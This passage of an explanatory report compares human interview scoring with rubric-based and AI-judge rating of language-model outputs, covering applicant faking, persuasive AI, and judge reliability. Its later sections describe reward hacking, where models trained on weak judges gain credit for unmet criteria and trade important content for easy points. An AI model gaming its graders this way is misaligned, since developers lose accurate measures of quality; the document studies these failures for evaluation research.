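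Structured interviews seem less open to this influence. In a 2014 review of research on structured interviews, Levashina, Campion and two colleagues found that interview ratings correlated .26 with self-promotion and .13 with other-focused tactics. With a correlation of .26, the applicant who promotes herself more in a random pair gets the higher rating 58% of the time. With .47, she would get it 66% of the time.

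The two reviews covered different studies and grouped the tactics differently, so structure may not account for the whole difference. A fair test would randomly assign applicants to structured and unstructured interviews and measure self-presentation the same way in both. On current evidence, structure probably reduces the influence of self-presentation but clearly doesn't eliminate it.

Some of the remaining correlation between self-promotion and ratings may be legitimate. Structured interviews often include questions that begin "Tell me about a time when", and an applicant who once calmed a furious guest has to praise herself to answer honestly. Strong applicants also have more successes to describe. The correlation therefore mixes *b*, the response to real quality, with *c*, the response to presentation. To separate them, researchers could have actors give answers with the same content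 warmly and then flatly, and compare how much the scores differ under each kind of interview.

The 18 articles also suggest that impression management sways the person it is aimed at more than it sways an observer. It correlated .27 with ratings given by that person and .11 with ratings given by an observer, and the second correlation was not statistically significant. An interviewer who has to ask questions, listen and respond may have little attention left for telling substance from manner, and a smile directed at her probably affects her more than one she sees on a recording. If so, the hotel could have one manager ask the questions and another score the answers. The studies did not randomly assign people to these roles, so the difference may have other causes.

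Experience also seems to help applicants. The correlation was .36 among people already in the labour market and .15 among students, so researchers who use students as mock applicants may underestimate how well experienced applicants can sway an interviewer. However, the correlation was somewhat lower in interviews for real jobs (.18) than in mock interviews (.24), perhaps because interviewers take more care when they will have to work with the person they hire.

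### Applicants who invent their answers

Anchored scales reward the content of answers, which gives applicants a reason to invent it. In 2007, Levashina and Campion developed a questionnaire on faking in interviews, using six studies with 1,346 people. It separately covers embellishing real experience, inventing experience, hiding something unfavourable, and ingratiation. Depending on the study, 85% to 99% of students had at least slightly improved their image. In a study of actual interviews, faking scores were related to whether applicants got a second interview or a job offer.

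Employers have no reliable way to stop candidates from faking in interviews. *Thou Shalt not Lie!* cites Weiss and Feldman's finding that 81% of interviewees told at least one lie in a 15-minute interview, and that they told 2.19 lies on average. It then reports three experiments with different countermeasures, none of which reduced faking or people's intention to fake. Warnings sometimes annoyed applicants. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews*, by Melchers, Buehl and Roulin, concludes that interviewers can hardly detect faking, and found little research on which elements of interview structure affect it.

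Melchers and colleagues report that faking does not consistently lower the validity of interviews, and that its effect on ratings is also mixed. Buehl, Melchers and colleagues examined both effects in a single study, *Tell Me Sweet Little Lies*. According to a press release from idw, a German science news service, interviews in which people faked predicted academic performance better than honest interviews did, but honest interviews were better at predicting voluntary engagement and helpfulness towards others.

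One plausible explanation is that faking well takes skill. An applicant has to work out what the interviewer wants and quickly make up a story that fits, and someone who can do that may also do well in exams. But skill at faking doesn't show that an applicant will help a colleague who has fallen behind. Faking is therefore a bigger problem for a hotel manager who mainly wants a kind supervisor than for one who wants a quick learner. The study was of students, so applying it to supervisors is only a guess.

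### Higher scores and lower validity

If coaching or faking raises every applicant's score by half a point, the ranking and the validity stay the same. But applicants fake to different degrees, and not all of them can afford a coach. The resulting uneven gains can change who gets hired while barely changing validity.

Suppose a structured interview has a validity of .42, and one applicant in five has paid for coaching that raises their score by one standard deviation but does nothing for later performance. Because so few people are coached, the gain adds only .16 to the variance of the scores, and validity falls to .42/√1.16, or .39. A researcher would need a very large sample to notice the difference. But if the employer hires the top tenth of applicants, about 55% of those hired will have been coached, compared with 20% of all applicants.

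Persuasive candidates can therefore exploit a valid interview. Validity describes the whole range of applicants, most of whom have no coach, but employers hire only the few at the top, where an extra standard deviation counts most. To find out whether an interview resists persuasion, researchers need to compare the later work of hires who presented themselves well with that of other hires who had the same score.

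### Telling applicants what will be scored

An employer could remove part of the coached applicants' advantage by telling everyone which aspects it will score. Suppose Dahl has drawn up rotas for years but doesn't realise that planning counts. When asked about a busy weekend, he describes the guests and never mentions the rota, so the manager gives him a 2 for planning. Berg guesses that the question is about planning and gets a 4. Part of the difference between their scores reflects how well each guesses what the manager is scoring. If the hotel announces the five aspects in advance, Dahl can talk about his rotas too.

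Whether announcing the aspects raises validity depends on the job. If sensing what the manager wants has nothing to do with the work, announcing them removes an irrelevant difference between candidates, and the scores should predict performance better. But a supervisor who senses what a manager wants may also sense what guests want. Announcing the aspects would then make the interview fairer but could make the scores less valid, because they would reflect less of that useful skill.

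How much the employer reveals also matters. If Dahl knows only that planning counts, he still has to supply his own example. If he also knows that a 5 requires a specific rota, an unexpected absence and a solution without overtime, he can make up a story with all three. Precise criteria stop a manager from scoring her general feeling, but an applicant who knows them can use them to invent an answer. Fixed questions create a similar risk, because applicants who have already been interviewed can pass them on.

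### Answers written by AI

Applicants can now have an AI system write an answer to almost any predictable interview question, which gives them some of the benefits of a coach at little cost. The validity estimates for structured interviews come from meta-analyses published in 1994 and 2014, before applicants had such help. Sackett and colleagues report that many readers asked about newer methods, such as video interviews that applicants record alone and automatic essay scoring. Their review covered only established methods, and in 2023 they did not yet have enough evidence to compare the new ones.

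If only some applicants use AI, the result should resemble the coaching example. The effect is different if everyone uses it, because AI that writes competent answers helps weak applicants more than strong ones. Suppose an interview has a validity of .42, and half the variance in its scores reflects real differences between applicants while the other half is error. If AI raises all the answers and halves the standard deviation of the real differences, while the error stays the same, validity falls to about .27. No applicant has gained an unfair lead over another, and the average score is higher, but the employer is less able to tell applicants apart.

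The main damage here is to *b* in the equation for testing resistance. When every answer has good content, manner also accounts for a larger share of the remaining differences, so separate scales could mostly measure how naturally each applicant delivers the text.

A preset follow-up question would help in a live interview. After each applicant describes her rota, the manager could ask what she would have changed if two people had called in sick. Someone who has drawn up rotas can answer at once. An applicant who records her answers alone or has a screen beside her in a video call could still get help with this question.

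The hotel can also give each applicant a work sample test, such as balancing a till or drafting a rota on the premises. Sackett and colleagues put the validity of work samples at .33, somewhat below that of structured interviews, so replacing the interview with one would probably reduce accuracy a little. The hotel can avoid that loss by using both. If the two scores correlate .30, their sum has a validity of about .47, and Berg can influence only the interview score by the way she speaks.

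## Which conditions carry over to rating AI outputs

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots, need ratings of the models' writing to compare models and train new ones. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer often has only the question and the answer, whereas the hotel manager could give Dahl a work-sample test or phone Berg's last employer.

### Scoring by preference and by rubric

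In a holistic judgment, the simplest method, a rater reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or gives each answer a single score. The alternative is a rubric, a list of criteria that the rater applies one by one. The rater can be a person or an AI judge, a language model instructed to evaluate another model's output. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics back to educational measurement and distinguishes analytic rubrics, which give each quality its own graded score, from atomic ones, which break quality down into yes-or-no questions.

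*ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the usual formula. Each criterion is worth a fixed number of points, and

score = (points for the criteria the answer meets) / (all the positive points available).

Suppose a rubric for medical advice awards 5 points for the right diagnosis, 3 for a suitable treatment and 2 for clear wording, and takes off 4 for a dangerous recommendation. An unclearly worded answer that gets the diagnosis and treatment right but adds something dangerous scores (5 + 3 − 4)/10, or .4. The rubric combines the points mechanically, using weights that someone chose in advance, so the research on improper linear models applies directly, including the warning that a sum lets strength in one area make up for a failing in another. But a judge still has to decide whether the answer meets each criterion.

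Rubric designers often justify their choices with research on people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had AI judges score one criterion at a time in their main tests, and cited Thorndike's 1920 study of the halo effect as one reason. But Thorndike found the effect in ratings of separate traits, so his study doesn't show that separate scales prevent it. A developer can separate the ratings more fully than Thorndike's employers could, by sending each criterion in a new request so that the AI judge can't see its other scores. The judge still reads the same answer each time, though, so qualities unrelated to the criterion could still affect the score.

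### Six conditions and how they change

| Condition | In the human studies | When rating AI outputs | Effect on the human findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A later outcome | Grades, survival, job performance | Often none, so someone's preference stands in for it | Weakens the claim that summed ratings predict better than an overall verdict |
| Separate sources | Often tests, records and exercises as well as interviews | One text for every criterion | Weakens the gain from adding ratings, which depends on low overlap |
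| Competent raters | Pathologists read slides, trained assessors watched exercises | The rater may know less than the author | Weakens the claim that people observe well even if they combine badly |
| Cases not written to win the rating | True of slides and most records, but not of interviews | The developer may have trained the model to please raters | Weakens any inference from better prediction to resistance |
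| Independent raters | People whose impressions are partly personal | AI judges that often make the same mistakes | Weakens the gain from giving each aspect to a different rater |
| Many similar cases | Sometimes | Usually | Strengthens the case for a fixed rule |

The most important difference is that people comparing rubric scores with overall ratings of AI advice or essays usually have no outcome to check them against. Einhorn could compare his pathologists' two kinds of rating only because he knew how long each patient had lived. But a programmer can run code against tests, and a forecaster can wait for the event, so the case for formulas applies almost unchanged to those outputs.

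Where no outcome exists, researchers commonly use human preferences instead. *ExecRubrics*, for example, counts a rubric as effective if it gives the higher score to the answer that people preferred. This test can favor a less accurate rubric. Suppose that people wrongly prefer the more fluent answer in 20 of 100 pairs and choose correctly in the other 80. A rubric that always scored the better answer higher would match 80% of their preferences, while one that made the same 20 mistakes would match all of them.

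Asking for more than one preference reduces this problem. In *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI systems on investment banking tasks, bankers compared pairs of documents without knowing which model had produced them, and chose the better one on formatting, on accuracy and overall. In one set of comparisons, the rubric scores matched their choices on accuracy much more closely than their choices on formatting, as the senior bankers who influenced the weights had intended. So the rubric doesn't seem to reward mainly polish. But the bankers' choices on accuracy are also judgments, and could contain some of the same errors as the rubric.

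Rating every criterion from the same text makes the ratings overlap. In HelpSteer2, a public collection of chatbot replies with human ratings, Rao and Callison-Burch report that correctness scores correlate .94 with overall helpfulness scores, no doubt partly because a wrong answer is rarely helpful. If the two scores were equally valid, adding them together would raise validity by only about 1.5% over either score alone, for example from .30 to .305.

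Unlike a pathologist, who can recognise an abnormal cell, a rater with no medical training can't tell whether a chatbot has named the right dose. A rubric can supply some of the missing knowledge. In HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, clinicians wrote criteria for each case, so a rater may only have to check whether the answer contains what they specified.

How much a rubric helps depends on who writes it. For *RubricBench* (2026), two people experienced in evaluating language models chose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. They matched the benchmark's labels 92% of the time with human-written criteria, but only 61% with criteria written by the AI model Gemini. Guessing would have given 50%. Gemini's own accuracy as a judge fell from 83% to 54% with the same change. The experiment compared two kinds of rubric, so it doesn't show whether raters do better with a rubric than without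 one.

### When people do the rating

Few experiments have had people rate the same AI outputs both holistically and criterion by criterion and compared both sets with an independent measure of accuracy. The best evidence comes from experiments that did only part of this.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) collected two kinds of rating for 900 texts, most of them written by language models. One group of online workers scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition, or a refusal to answer a reasonable request. In a regression of the overall scores on the error marks, refusals lowered the score most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less.

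These results suggest that overall ratings give too little weight to accuracy, but the regression may exaggerate this. Random error in a predictor usually shrinks its weight, and workers agreed least about factual errors (.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (.94). Some of the low weight may therefore arise because the second group marked factual errors poorly, rather than because the first group was indifferent to them.

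The marks for separate errors also influenced one another. As a check, Hosking and colleagues included some answers that a model had written to a different question. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the question. This looks like a halo effect, and it is better evidence of one than a high correlation between ratings would be, because the mismatch made the answers less relevant without making them less accurate.

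A confident style can alter ratings of accuracy too. Hosking and colleagues gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, then compared workers' marks with their own careful marks on a sample. Workers missed more factual errors in assertive answers, even though they marked factual errors as a separate item. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The instructions may have changed the content as well as the tone, and the researchers' marks are an imperfect standard. Still, raters have little reason to rely on tone. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) found a correlation of only .06 between the assertiveness of a model's text and the model's internal certainty. Direct replications of the effect on raters with current models are hard to find. The closest recent evidence is in *AI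 out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), where the share of false claims in a conversation correlated only .05 with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. But confident wording did not explain why AI systems persuaded people better than humans did, so tone is probably only one of several things that can mislead a rater.

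### When AI judges do the rating

Researchers have compared overall and separate scoring more often with AI judges, mostly on student essays. They usually measure agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open models on three collections of essays. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached .60 agreement with human raters on ASAP 2.0, where each essay by an American school pupil has one overall score. On two collections of essays by people learning English, it reached .32 for the six traits in ELLIPSE and .41 for the three traits in DREsS. Agreement was higher with one overall score, but the number of scores may not be the cause,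 because the writers, essays and scales also differed between the collections. The model also agreed with people almost as well on one ELLIPSE trait, cohesion (.57), as it did on overall quality in ASAP 2.0.

Much of the poor agreement on other traits comes from harshness. On grammar, the model scored essays 1.04 points lower than people did on a five-point scale, and its agreement was only .20. Kappa can be written as

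2 × covariance / (variance of the human scores + variance of the model's scores + squared difference between their averages).

For grammar, the squared difference is about 1.08, more than the two variances combined (.77). Raising all the model's grammar scores by 1.04 would therefore lift agreement from .20 to about .49 without changing how it ranks the essays. Kucia and colleagues recommend estimating such offsets from a small set of human-scored essays and correcting for them. They suggest that human raters may be lenient about grammar when the meaning is clear. If so, the offset reflects a difference in standards, and the data don't show which standard is right.

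*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it uses several methods on the same essays with the same judges. The figures below show agreement with the overall human scores in ASAP 2.0.

| AI judge | One overall score | Separate traits, then combined | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | .46 | .56 | .46 |
| GPT-4o | .44 | .49 | .45 |
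| Llama 3.1 8B | .20 | .42 | .32 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | .48 | .49 | .38 |

Scoring an essay's traits separately worked best for all four AI judges, although the gain was negligible for the largest Llama model. Breaking the scoring down further into a checklist worked less well, and sometimes no better than giving one overall score. The gain for the smallest model suggests that decomposition helps weak judges most. All four models date from 2024, so current judges may gain less.

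Llama 3.1 70B rated the same essays in two studies, and the results show how much the instructions matter. When it gave one overall score, it reached .60 in Kucia and colleagues' study and .48 in Hong and colleagues'. That difference is far larger than the .01 it gained from scoring traits separately. Kucia and colleagues also found that a full description of the scoring standards improved the model's overall scores from .53 to .60 but worsened its trait scores in ELLIPSE from .32 to .24. A developer who tries only one set of instructions could therefore easily credit or blame the scoring method for an effect of the instructions.

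Rao and Callison-Burch asked more narrowly whether an AI judge does worse when it sees all the criteria together instead of one at a time. In September 2026 they ran three low-priced models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on 1,021 texts from seven public benchmarks, which they arranged in nine sets. The judges made 5,003 decisions about whether, or how well, a text met a criterion. In one mode, each request contained a single criterion. In the other, the judge read the whole rubric at once but still gave a verdict on every criterion. Both modes are decomposed judgment, so the study doesn't test an overall score.

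The two modes were equivalent to within five percentage points in 16 of the 27 comparisons, one for each judge on each set. Another 7 comparisons were inconclusive, and 4 showed a significant difference. These are the four, with the share of verdicts that exactly matched the human label.

| Judge and texts | One criterion at a time | Whole rubric at once |
|---|---|---|
| Luna, essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 14% | 20% |
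| Gemini, essays by English learners (ELLIPSE) | 30% | 36% |
| Luna, answers to everyday questions (LFQA) | 72% | 66% |
| Gemini, chatbot replies (HelpSteer2) | 55% | 50% |

Only the two gains on ELLIPSE remained significant after Rao and Callison-Burch corrected their main test for 27 comparisons. If reading the criteria together created a damaging halo, the whole-rubric mode should generally do worse, but it did better on the essays where the judges were least accurate. A halo could still have been present in both modes, because the judge read the same text in each. Changing the mode altered 12% to 24% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Repeating the same whole-rubric request altered 7% to 14% on a smaller sample, so much of the difference between modes is random variation.

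The judges also scored the ELLIPSE essays harshly, as Llama had. When they scored one criterion at a time, their scores were lower than the human raters' by an average of 1.28 levels for Luna, 0.77 for Gemini and 1.16 for DeepSeek. Reading the whole rubric reduced the gap to 1.05 for Luna and 0.67 for Gemini, but widened it slightly to 1.22 for DeepSeek. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that aren't in the written criteria.

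### Agreement between AI judges

Several AI judges can agree closely and still be wrong. In Rao and Callison-Burch's data, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on all seven datasets with graded scales. On ELLIPSE, their agreement averaged .38 with one another and .18 with the human labels. The comparison included Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities rather than text. On items where Jev was most confident but wrong, the three language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 50%.

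Assigning each criterion to a different AI judge may therefore achieve little. In the earlier shared-error model, using five managers reduced the effect of impressions only if the managers didn't share them. AI judges from three companies seem closer to the case where all five managers share a favorable impression of Berg.

Agreement with the human labels is also a poor measure of how well a judge reads the answers. For the everyday questions, someone who knew only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote each answer could match 68% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better. For the HelpSteer2 replies, giving every reply the same score would match 60% of the labels, more than any of the three language models did.

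*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim that rubrics produce agreement. Three AI judges scored 16 language models on 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. When the judges gave each answer one overall score, they agreed on the rank of only 7 models. When they used about 13 yes-or-no criteria for each conversation, they agreed on 14, and with about a third of the criteria removed, they agreed on all 16.

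This is evidence about reliability, and some of the agreement comes from averaging about 13 verdicts instead of relying on one score. The researchers also used the same 16 models' results to decide which criteria to remove, dropping those that the weakest model met and the two strongest failed. GPT-5.2, one of the competing models, wrote the criteria, so any bias in them would affect all three judges equally. The disagreement under overall scoring was also smaller than it sounds, because the judges' rankings still correlated .99 on average.

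An AI judge's verdict on a criterion may not depend on the answer. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, generated 493 pairs of medical answers in which one answer was meant to satisfy a criterion and the other to violate it. Their AI judge correctly reversed its verdict in only 38% of the pairs. A classifier that saw only the text of the criterion could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. The judge was a small model from 2024, and some of the generated answers may not have differed as intended. But a developer can easily run the same check on a newer judge, and unlike agreement between judges, it measures *b*, the response to real quality.

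Measuring *c* requires the opposite, changing the style while keeping the content the same. *Style over Substance?* (2026) did this for AI systems that review scientific papers, using versions of papers in native-sounding and non-native English and checking that the rewriting had preserved the facts. When a reviewer's decision changed between versions, it favored each version about equally often, so fluency in English gave no systematic advantage. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of presentation and doesn't compare rubrics with overall scores.

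### A stronger persuader than a job candidate

Studies of interviews involved people of ordinary persuasive skill. Berg may be charming, but the manager has met charming applicants before. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether current AI systems are more persuasive than the best people they could recruit. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a human or an AI system that was trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

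The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters. The AI systems also beat 19 professional canvassers by 5.9 points. None of the 275 individual persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the average for AI. When 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI system that had beaten them, they did not improve significantly.

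The AI systems apparently won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per message and replied almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the system did no better than the debaters who had practised. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

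An anchored interview scale makes Berg's smile irrelevant by giving points for specific evidence, but an AI system persuades by supplying what looks like specific evidence. Limiting its output lowered people's ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation. A criterion such as "supports its claims with facts" could therefore reward apparent evidence whether or not it is true.

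Unlike people rating AI outputs, interviewers also control the questions and the time. Different applicants charm different interviewers, but one AI system can write answers for thousands of raters, so whatever makes its answers persuasive will affect many of them. Hiring more raters won't average out that effect. A company could give all answers the same word limit, which would remove some of the advantage of longer answers but might also remove useful information.

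The people in these experiments were targets of persuasion, not raters told to look for faults, and the researchers had instructed the AI systems to persuade them. A chatbot answering an ordinary question has no such instruction. The effect also fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered again, but that helps little when a rater gives the score immediately after reading. Nobody used a rubric, so the experiments show how strongly persuasive text can influence people but not whether rating each criterion separately would reduce that influence.

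### A fluent answer with one wrong number

Suppose the law requires 11 hours of rest between shifts, and the hotel manager, who doesn't know the law, asks two AI systems how to schedule staff who work late shifts. Answer A gives the requirement as 9 hours, names a regulation, and sets out an elegant rota based on that figure. Answer B gives the correct figure and a clumsier rota.

She first gives each answer an overall score out of 10. A gets 9 and B gets 6. She then scores both from 1 to 5 on each of five criteria.

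| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the question | 5 | 4 |
| Factual accuracy | 4 | 4 |
| Clear writing | 5 | 3 |
| Specific support | 5 | 3 |
| Practical to use | 5 | 4 |
| Sum | 24 | 18 |

The rubric made her think about accuracy but gave her no way to judge it. Answer A is consistent with itself, and the rota does leave 9 hours between shifts. If the law had required 9 hours, she would have read the same text and given the same scores. More criteria would not help if she still had to judge them all from the text and what she already knew.

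Now a colleague who hasn't seen either answer receives only the two claims, that the minimum rest is 9 hours and that it is 11. He looks up the law and finds the first is false. The manager changes the accuracy scores to 1 for A and 5 for B.

| Method | Answer A | Answer B | Error found? | Preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 9 | 6 | No | A |
| Five criteria | 24 | 18 | No | A |
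| Five criteria with a fact check | 21 | 19 | Yes | A |
| The same, but a false central claim rules an answer out | Out | 19 | Yes | B |

Only the outside evidence revealed the error. Even then, answer A kept its lead because its points for good writing and specific support outweighed the false claim. The manager also needs a rule that an answer fails if its central claim is wrong.

The outside evidence can come from an expert instead of a search. An employment lawyer would have known the right figure and could have written a rubric with the criterion "says that the minimum rest is 11 hours". The manager could have caught some other errors unaided, such as a rota that left only 8 hours between shifts after promising 9. Asking an AI judge to quote the passage behind each score, as Hong and colleagues do, would not have exposed the wrong figure, because a quotation shows only that the answer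 contains the claim.

*In Crowd Veritas* (2025), a study of fact-checking by online workers, gives some evidence that looking things up helps. Workers made fewer errors on statements for which they tended to justify their rating with text copied from a web page. This is only a correlation, and statements with a clear answer online may have been easier. A fact check can also go wrong if the checker relies on a source recommended in the answer, so the manager's colleague should find the law independently.

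An AI system can produce claims faster than anyone can verify them. At three minutes per check, verifying the 37 claims in a typical AI conversation from Hackenburg and colleagues' study would take nearly two hours. Checking a random sample is quicker but riskier. If two of the 37 claims are false and the rater checks ten at random, she has a 53% chance of missing both. She would do better to start with the claims the advice depends on, such as the hours of rest in answer A.

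## What changes when AI systems are trained on the ratings

A psychiatric patient's questionnaire scores stay the same whether the hospital adds them up, weights them or ignores them. Job applicants adapt a little to how they are rated, since some pay for coaching, but each has only a few interviews. A language model trained on ratings makes many thousands of attempts, and its developer adjusts it after every batch to score higher on the next.

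### Generate, score, reinforce

Developers call the method reinforcement learning. Each round has three steps.

1. The model generates several answers to the same question.
2. A judge scores each answer, for example by checking it against a rubric and adding up the points.
3. Software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely and answers like the low-scoring ones less likely.

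The adjusted model then starts the next round. A common version of this training, called GRPO, subtracts the group's average from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If a group averages .60 with a standard deviation of .05, an answer that scores .70 counts as +2. A judge's errors therefore do harm when they favour some answers over others, but not when the judge is equally generous to every answer.

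Training in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) ran for 600 rounds, each with 32 questions and eight answers per question, for a total of about 154,000 scored answers. Few companies could pay experts to read that many, so a cheap AI model usually acts as the judge. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the score but the quality it stands for stays the same or falls.

### Choosing among finished answers

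Suppose first that nobody trains anything. A developer scores a pile of finished answers and keeps the best one. Let

score = quality + error,

where quality and error are independent and normally distributed. The covariance of quality with the score is then just the variance of quality, because the error adds nothing to it. Dividing by the variance of the score gives the share of a high score's advantage that we should expect to be real:

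variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error).

With a quality variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.25, quality accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in ratings. An answer that scores 2 points above average is probably about 1.6 points better than average, and the other 0.4 is error.

Choosing from more answers increases the error in the winner's score, but it also improves the winning answer. The best of 16 answers scores about 1.97 points above average, of which 1.58 reflect better quality, while the best of 1,000 scores about 3.62 above, of which 2.90 do. On these assumptions, the developer can always expect a higher-scoring answer to be better.

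The result depends on the errors being normally distributed. Suppose one answer in a hundred fools the judge and gets five extra points. A set of 100 answers then has a 63% chance of containing at least one such answer, which will nearly always get the highest rating even though its quality is probably average.

### How training enlarges the error

Suppose one answer in a hundred fools the judge. A developer who selects the highest-rated answer ends up with that one, but selecting it doesn't create new errors. A developer who trains a model on the ratings reinforces whatever made the answer succeed, so two answers in a hundred might fool the judge in the next round, then four, and eventually most of them.

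Training can also change how quality and error are related. Let *V* be the variance of quality among the model's current answers, *W* the variance of the error, and *C* the covariance between the two. The real share of a high score's advantage is then

(*V* + *C*) / (*V* + *W* + 2*C*).

At the start, with the figures above and *C* at zero, the real share is 80%. Later the model may have learned most of what it can, so its answers hardly differ in quality. If *V* has dropped to .05, the real share is only 17%. If the material that pleases the judge also makes an answer worse, for instance by burying the useful advice, *C* is negative. With *C* at −.08, the share is −21%, so each extra point of score comes with a loss of about a fifth of a point in quality, and further training makes the answers worse. These later values are invented, but they show how the same judge can help at first and do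 harm later.

Yang, Guo and colleagues observed this rise and fall in *Rubric Dropout* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical rubrics with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, the training judge and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both graded the model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. Harsher grading alone would explain lower scores throughout, but not the decline. However, the stronger judge may have marked down the trained model's style for reasons unrelated to quality.

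### Why equal weights stop being safe

Equal weights worked well in Dawes's data because the choice of weights did not change how each predictor related to the outcome. A patient could not easily raise one score to make up for another, but a model can during training, which pushes it towards whichever points are easiest to gain.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to answer hotel managers' questions about shifts. The rubric has one criterion that matters most, giving the correct legal rest period, and four easy ones, such as including a sample rota. At first the model meets the important criterion 40% of the time and each easy one 50% of the time, so with equal weights it scores (.4 + 4 × .5)/5, or 48%. After training, its score rises to 80% because it meets each easy criterion 95% of the time, even though it gives the correct rest period only 20% of the time.

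Doubling the weight of the rest period hardly helps, because the score still rises from 47% to 70%. The developer would have to make it count more than nine times as much as each easy criterion before the score fell. Two sensible sets of weights usually rank a fixed set of answers in much the same way, but in training both can reward a model for meeting more of the easy criteria while dropping an important one.

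*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes a test that can find such trades before training starts. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the rubric score changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, and a harmless paraphrase raised it by about the same amount. In the equation for testing resistance, *b*, the response to real quality, was close to zero for the content that mattered most.

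A criterion also stops being useful once every answer meets it. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that late in one training run, all eight answers received full rubric credit on 41.2% of questions. The rubric could no longer distinguish between those answers, and reweighting its criteria would not have helped. Some of the credit was undeserved. Scores fell when the researchers had the answers regraded with no credit for mere statements that the answer was correct.

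### When the judge credits what isn't there

Training on a rubric can go wrong if the judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important, in which case even a perfect judge would reward the wrong answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, May 2026), a paper from the data company Scale AI, studied the two failures separately.

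They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions, each with its own weighted criteria. For each subject, they ran the training once with a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three other AI models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, regraded answers to 300 test questions per subject but did not influence the training.

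Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly credited and measured the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | from 39% to 65% | from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the panel rejected most of the improvements that the weak judge credited. The share of rejected credits can rise because real improvements run out, even if the model doesn't produce false credits any faster. Training with the weak judge did produce some real improvement. The panel's score for the medical answers rose from .25 to .38 before slipping to .36. On HealthBench, which played no part in the training, the model's score rose from 21% to 29% by step 200 and then fell to 28%. With the strong judge, it reached 32% and stayed there. When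 the team repeated the weak-judge medical training with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits rose by about 25 percentage points, as it had for the smaller model.

The judges mostly failed in three ways. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole (36% of cases), credited something the answer only implied or didn't fully support (35%), or accepted related content that didn't meet the requirement (29%). The strong judge made about a seventh as many of these errors as the weak one, in nearly the same proportions.

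A developer could easily have underestimated the difference between the two judges. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the judges' ratings with those of medical and science experts on answers by older models that had not trained against either judge. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the strong judge scored about 80 in both subjects, while the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. This gap of four to six points became far larger under training. A judge's agreement with experts on existing answers doesn't show how reliable its ratings will be when a model is trained to raise them.

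In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether a judge gives credit based on what an answer contains. They took 1,000 answers that a judge had marked as meeting a criterion and deleted everything that could satisfy it, leaving the general remarks. GPT-4o mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4 mini in 69.8%. When Fan and Yoon instead deleted the general remarks and kept the required content, the rates were 93.1% and 95.0%, only 11 and 25 points higher.

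### When the rubric leaves something out

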